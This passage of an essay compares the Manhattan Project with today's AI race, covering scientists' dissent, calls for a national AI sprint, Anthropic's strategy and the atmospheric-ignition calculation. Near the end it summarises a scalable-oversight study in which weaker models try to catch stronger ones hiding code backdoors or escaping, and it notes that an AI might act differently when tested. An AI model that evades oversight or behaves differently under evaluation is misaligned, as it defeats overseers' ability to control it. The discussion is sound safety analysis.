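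By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany had no bomb, and only one scientist left Los Alamos on moral grounds. He was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team. Rhodes told Patel that Rotblat left in May 1945, when he heard that Germany had been defeated. But Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article *Leaving the bomb project*, that he asked to leave towards the end of 1944, when it became evident that the Germans had abandoned their project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. His version is the better evidence because, even forty years later, he is unlikely to have misremembered sailing on Christmas Eve.

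Rotblat left five months before the war in Europe ended, because the danger that had brought him to Los Alamos was gone. His colleagues had the same reason to leave that winter, and a stronger one when Germany surrendered in May.

Rotblat began to have doubts in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat asked to leave, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of being a spy. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but he still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues therefore never heard his argument for leaving, which might have made them consider leaving too.

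He had asked some of them for their reasons, before and after. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide.

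Rhodes gave Patel a more sympathetic explanation through Victor Weisskopf, who later wrote of being at Los Alamos "in the midst of the darkest part of our science". Bohr had given people there a reason to go on by suggesting that so terrible a weapon might end large wars. Oppenheimer had made a similar promise when recruiting them. He couldn't tell them what they would be making, but he said it would end this war and might end all war. A scientist who had joined on those terms could justify staying even without the threat of a German bomb.

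Most of the organised dissent came from Chicago, where the main work had finished by 1943 and scientists had time to think about the consequences. Unfortunately, the project also needed them less by then. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck, a refugee from Germany, produced the Franck Report. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race, and it proposed first showing the bomb to the world in some uninhabited place. Franck had been an officer in the German unit that introduced chlorine gas in the First World War, and he came to regret it deeply.

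The government asked four leading scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, to look for a harmless demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender. They reluctantly concluded that there wasn't one. On 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the terms of surrender in detail and had refused them. The petition never reached him. Ord thinks it mainly encouraged Groves to act against Szilard and to dismiss many of the other signers.

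James Byrnes, Truman's choice for Secretary of State, had already told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. A petition could do little against that argument, which grew stronger as spending rose.

Hansen is more impressed by what the scientists did after the war. They lobbied for a civilian agency to control atomic energy and got one, and they founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. These were real successes, but they came only once the scientists could speak in public, too late to affect the use of the bomb. The scientists had the most power before the government committed itself, when the government could not begin without them. This is probably the most useful part of the history for AI researchers. Anyone who plans to join a project and object later should ask what the project will still need from them by then.

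### Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

Many Americans have drawn the opposite lesson, that a country facing a dangerous rival should do what Groves did. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and obtain advanced AI (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The federal website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* now says the country is in a race and intends to win it. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" meant to keep America in the lead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026).

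Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, and predicted that the American government would take over its development in some form. He also argued that a comfortable lead over China would be safer, because it would let the United States slow down at the dangerous moment, which it could not do if the two countries were level.

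That argument deserves a serious answer because it applies even to people who fear the technology more than the rival. It also passes part of Belfield's test, since capable Chinese laboratories plainly exist, whereas there was no German crash programme. Its weakness is that it relies on a lead, which spies and copying can shorten. A government that has spent years telling the public it must win will also find it hard to slow down once it is ahead.

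Opponents also dispute the premise. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, written in reply to a call from the Department of Energy, argues that no enemy today justifies such a programme and that outpacing rivals won't make anyone safe. It is a polemic and hardly considers what would happen if only one side stopped. Belfield's argument is more careful, because he would accept a sprint if there were good evidence that a rival had begun one.

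Rhodes has a different objection to proposals for a new "Manhattan Project", which is that the basic science of the bomb was already known. He told Patel that "the idea was all there at the very beginning", within days of the news of fission. Groves then had to build factories based on known physics. This account is slightly too simple, because the plutonium bomb also required inventing a way to crush a ball of plutonium inwards with precisely shaped explosives. Ord doubts the designers would have managed it in time without three exceptional experts, though they knew exactly what they needed the explosives to do.

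AI developers know how to make models more capable by spending more, so a crash programme would probably work if the aim were simply more capability. They have no comparable understanding of how to make a very capable system reliably do what people want. Rhodes's objection is therefore strongest against a national project meant to reach AGI safely.

### Anthropic's case for staying in front

AI companies make their own version of the argument for racing. In October 2026 Dario Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted the reply. Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He said that the forces behind this are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".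 In terms of the formula, he claims that a careful company at the frontier reduces C for everybody.

Amodei listed things Anthropic had done to its own disadvantage, including adopting strong safeguards against biological weapons, supporting a California safety law, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these hurt the company, though he thinks it had to do several of them for other reasons. Calvin's list included Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled that comment better.

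A month later, on the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI (systems that build better systems) could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They also reported that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, nearly what Belfield had imagined a national sprint would cost in a year.

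The signatories include people who want to halt AI development and people who want it to go as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they rarely agree on anything about AI, so we can't infer from their signatures what Anthropic should do instead. The statement also acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing, and it doesn't answer Amodei's claim that a careful company does more good at the front than behind. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the signatories, comes closer to answering it in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he isn't sure whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he thinks anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

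The organisers' most specific complaint is about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, and if rivals would carry on regardless, a pause by one company might achieve little. But the scientists at Los Alamos had no such commitment, and their flexibility led few of them to stop. They had never agreed on what would make them stop, so when the German threat disappeared, each had to decide alone, under secrecy rules and with a career to lose, and only Rotblat left.

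## How far the comparison between the bomb and AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. Hatz selected them by searching academic databases and the web, and grouped them by the problem they address. Some look at the 1940s, when scientists and governments first tried to control fission. Others deal with strategy between rival powers, with international agencies and treaties, or with domestic safety rules, where the usual model is the regulation of nuclear power stations. Rhodes's book mainly covers the same period as the studies of the 1940s.

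Hatz argues that much of the work comparing AI with nuclear weapons doesn't need the two to be alike, though critics often object that they are too different for the comparison to help. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings about plans that failed, such as the Baruch Plan. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once considered handing the bomb to an international body.

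Her selection favours that conclusion a little. She left out work that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations, so work by sceptics who thought the exercise pointless would seldom have qualified. She also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI, which is reasonable but means that no difference could count against the comparison. Nuclear history can suggest what to look for in AI, but one has to look at the differences to find out whether AI follows the same pattern.

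### Where the technologies differ

A nuclear weapon has one use, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz reports that scholars therefore tend not to call the whole competition over AI an arms race, though they accept the term for military systems. Restricting AI may also deprive a country of medical research and office software, whereas it can give up a class of missile and lose little else.

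But rivals can take serious risks without building weapons. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines an arms race with a race for patents. In the model, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. "Technology race" is a more accurate name than "arms race", and Belfield's warning about imaginary races also applies to technology races.

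Another difference is that the American government owned the bomb and could have cancelled it with an order, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. A government that wants to stop one has to legislate or bargain, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing is only as effective as each government's control over its own firms. Private contractors also did most of the work on the bomb, so the contrast is only partial. Ord puts the contractors' peak workforce, in June 1944, at a little over 125,000, excluding several thousand military staff. But the government kept the power to decide, and it could take that power over AI if it chose to.

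The cost of the bomb shows why ownership has changed. The American programme spent $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Ord gives two incompatible figures for its share of GDP at the peak, a two-thousandth and 0.4%. The 0.4%, which is Belfield's figure, is right. By Ord's own breakdown, the whole programme cost about 0.75% of a year's GDP, and 51% of that was spent in 1944, which makes 0.38%. The two-thousandth is too low by a factor of nearly eight.

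The bomb programme's cost was small in wartime, equal to nine days of American military spending, but it would have been very hard to raise that much privately for a weapon that might not work. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised roughly twice as much, even allowing for inflation since 2016. Investors can therefore fund a sprint in AI without a president like Roosevelt approving it.

An AI model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, but points out that a bomb needs rare materials and complex plants, while a model spreads cheaply once someone releases the weights. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check it against records, but there is no comparable way to count copies of a file.

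The usual answer is to control the chips. According to Hatz's summary, Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that governments can control advanced chips in ways they can't control data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Baker argued in 2023 that verifying an AI treaty could become something like verifying a nuclear one, which inspectors have done before, provided they concentrate on hardware and develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that nuclear history has no real parallel to the release of a trained model. Controlling chips can slow the training of new systems, but it does much less about a system that is already on the internet.

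Controlling uranium was a less effective way to control the bomb than this debate tends to assume. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, according to Ord, but low-grade ore was too common for the monopoly to last. Centrifuges later made enrichment far cheaper, much as better training methods let a developer do more with the same chips. In both cases, controlling the scarce input delays rivals, but it is hard to know in advance for how long.

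AI has had no event like Hiroshima. Several of the writers Hatz reviews think governments agree less about the danger of AI because nothing has yet shown it to everyone at once. Hiroshima's effect can't be explained by the death toll alone, since by Ord's figures the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about 100,000 people in a day, which may be more than either atomic bomb killed. But at Hiroshima the damage came from a single bomb dropped by a single aircraft, which left no doubt about the cause. AI could do as much harm and still leave people arguing over what was responsible.

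But agreement on the danger may matter less than it seems, because Hiroshima did not lead to international control in 1946. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw an advantage in keeping the bomb from everyone else. If they are right, a similar agreement on AI would require a shared vulnerability that is now missing.

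Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence for AI that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each power would not try to seize a decisive lead because its rivals could attack the data centres and other infrastructure it relied on. The idea is ingenious, but it requires each side to know how close the other is to such a lead, and the Allies did not learn until late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

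The last and most fundamental difference is that AI agents choose many of their own steps, whereas a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. Deterrence and treaties could therefore concentrate on the people who gave the orders to use the bomb. In August 2026 The Information mentioned a recent series of cyberattacks by AI agents. A government that wins a race to build a very capable AI system might not be able to direct it the way it could direct the use of a bomb.

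With most present AI systems, people still set the tasks and can usually switch the systems off, and the worst uses would probably start with a human decision. This is less reassuring about the more capable systems that companies are trying to build. Nuclear strategy has little to offer there, because it never had to consider a weapon with intentions of its own. The closest Rhodes's story comes to a danger from the device itself is Edward Teller's question, three years before the first test, about whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

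### Could the bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to consider a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen react, the fire would spread around the world. Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who recalled thinking that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than running such a risk.

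Hans Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he calculated how readily two nitrogen nuclei would react, found it "just incredibly unlikely", and soon convinced Teller. Emil Konopinski and others later did the calculation more thoroughly at Los Alamos. They compared the energy that hot air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose as radiation, since the reactions would die out if the losses were greater. Even when they chose the more dangerous value for every quantity they were unsure of, the losses exceeded the gains.

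Their 1946 report concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin of safety shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have produced them. The report recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

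In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) explained why he trusted the conclusion that a bomb would not ignite the air or the oceans. The energies involved were lower than those physicists ordinarily used in the laboratory, so they were applying a well-tested theory in a range where they expected no surprises. He also pointed to stars, which contain the same elements as air and water and burn for billions of years without exploding. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, whereas the air around a bomb would reach about a million. Bethe used stars only as supporting evidence because, he admitted, the temperatures inside them were partly a matter of theory.

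Ord is less satisfied with the calculation, because wartime secrecy prevented anyone outside the project from reviewing it and the people who made it wanted the bomb to work. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, whose designers wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing. They expected a yield of five megatons, but the bomb exploded with three times that force. Ord doubts that anyone could have put the chance of a serious mistake in the earlier calculation below 1%.

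The comparison is somewhat unfair to Bethe. The Castle Bravo designers were making their best estimate of a yield, so a single overlooked reaction was enough to make it wrong, whereas the ignition calculation deliberately exaggerated the danger and left room for several errors. Still, Ord's remedy, a second team assigned to find reasons why the air might burn, would have required almost no resources. The Germans worried about a similar disaster and apparently did less about it. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer when he asked whether a chain reaction would certainly stay under control.

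Bethe calculated that an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers can't yet do a similar calculation for their own systems. He had a specific mechanism to examine, a theory that experiments had confirmed, and a worst case that he could put limits on. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a system much more capable than people would behave. A capable AI system, unlike the nitrogen in the atmosphere, might also behave differently when someone is testing it.

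Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI safety, thinks companies should attempt the calculation anyway. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported his proposal that they calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. His own calculations gave a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

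The name has a doubtful history. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating that the odds of ignition were slightly less than one in three million. Bethe later said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all. Whatever Compton told her, the physicists had settled the question by showing that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, which is a much better answer than a probability.

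Tegmark's proposal comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), a paper he wrote with three students. They had language models play games in which a weaker "Guard" tries to catch or contain a stronger "Houdini". From the results, they estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one. They set the total gap in ability at 400 points on the chess rating scale, a gap at which the better player would be expected to win ten games out of eleven.

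| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a backdoor hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Tegmark's 90% is close to the failure rate in the last two games, but the rate in debate was only about 48%. The paper also acknowledges that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The method is a sensible way to compare forms of oversight, and the results are discouraging enough to matter, but they can't yet be used to estimate how likely a company is to lose control of a real system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which Tegmark helped to produce, lists measuring the reliability of such oversight as research still to be done.

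The Information reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" for civilisation at 25%. That is a personal judgement, and it is about 83,000 times the limit of three in a million in Buck's story. If Compton meant what he said, he would have stopped the project at a far lower risk than Amodei's. Amodei could reply that other companies would carry on without him. Compton had a similar problem, since a German bomb would have ignited the same air. But a proof that the air would burn would have given every government, including Hitler's, the same reason to stop. Nobody can offer such a proof about AI, so each company acts on its own guess.

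### What the book leaves out

The comparison also depends on how well the book describes the bomb project. The historian Barton Hacker, reviewing it in 1990, complained that it pays no sustained attention to institutions. Grants and prizes simply appear when a scientist needs them, and experiments fill many more pages than building factories, although the project rivalled the prewar American car industry in size. Barton Bernstein, who has written extensively on the decision to use the bomb, admired the book but thought that its storytelling sometimes displaced analysis, favoured vivid material over important material and encouraged an uncritical use of sources. Robert Seidel, by contrast, thought Rhodes had used his sources critically.

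Ord's figures support Hacker. All the scientific work accounted for about 8% of the cost, and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the uranium-235 and the plutonium, for 80%. About 500,000 people worked on the project at some point, partly because bad conditions made so many quit and they had to be replaced, but only some 6,000 to 10,000 were scientists. Rhodes spends the first third of the book on the science before fission, and Higinbotham, in *More Than a History of the Bomb*, put the share at almost half. Cost is a poor measure of importance, since no amount of construction could have replaced the few people who understood implosion. But someone who knew the project only from the book would have a distorted idea of what most of its people did.

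The distortion matters for AI because readers who see themselves in the physicists may overestimate how much researchers decide. The people who finance data centres, supply the electricity and make the chips influence the pace of the technology as much as researchers do, but few of Rhodes's main characters had comparable roles. AI researchers might learn more about their own position from a history of procurement than from Rhodes's book.

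Ord's report isn't an independent check on this point, because it relies on Rhodes for many of the episodes it cites, including Mark Oliphant's flight to America and Szilard's campaign for secrecy. Ord argues that individuals changed the course of the project, sometimes by a year or more, and he recommends Rhodes's book to anyone who wants a feel for this. He concedes that his list of influential people probably favours those whose actions were easiest to observe, and a vivid narrative history makes that bias worse.

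Later historians have filled some of the gaps. HistoryNet (2013) singles out Robert Norris's *Racing for the Bomb*, on General Groves, and Richard Frank's *Downfall*, on the end of the war with Japan, but notes that nobody has since attempted anything on Rhodes's scale.

### Rhodes on AI

Rhodes has been asked about AI at least twice, and he sounded more alarmed the first time. In 2023 he told Patel that AI would be "at least as transformative as nuclear weapons" and nuclear energy, and that people had no idea what was coming. He wanted laws around it, and said that laws on nuclear weapons had achieved some success. When The Information visited him in 2026, he said he was struck most by the "moral panic", which he had seen with every new technology. Preachers in seventeenth-century England called coal the devil's excrement, and people protested against the first cars too. He thinks people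 slowly surround a technology with social, legal, moral and cultural controls until it becomes an ordinary human thing.

These views are compatible, since a technology can change the world and still come under control. Makrehchi reaches a similar conclusion from a longer list of examples, from writing to the internet, though he allows that AI could still cause a catastrophe that no institution was ready for. The difficulty is that control comes slowly. People learned to regulate coal and cars by living through the damage and correcting it, and no single accident with either could have ended that process. Igniting the atmosphere would have ended it, so Bethe's calculation had to come before the test. Past panics can't show which kind of danger AI is, because people can only look back on them from a world that survived.

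Rhodes was not relaxed about the bomb either. He told Patel that nuclear weapons had limited war only by hanging a sword of Damocles over everybody's head. He is now writing a comic novel about a group of children who are the only people left after robots take over. He told The Information that "the robots are so stupid and the children are so bright."
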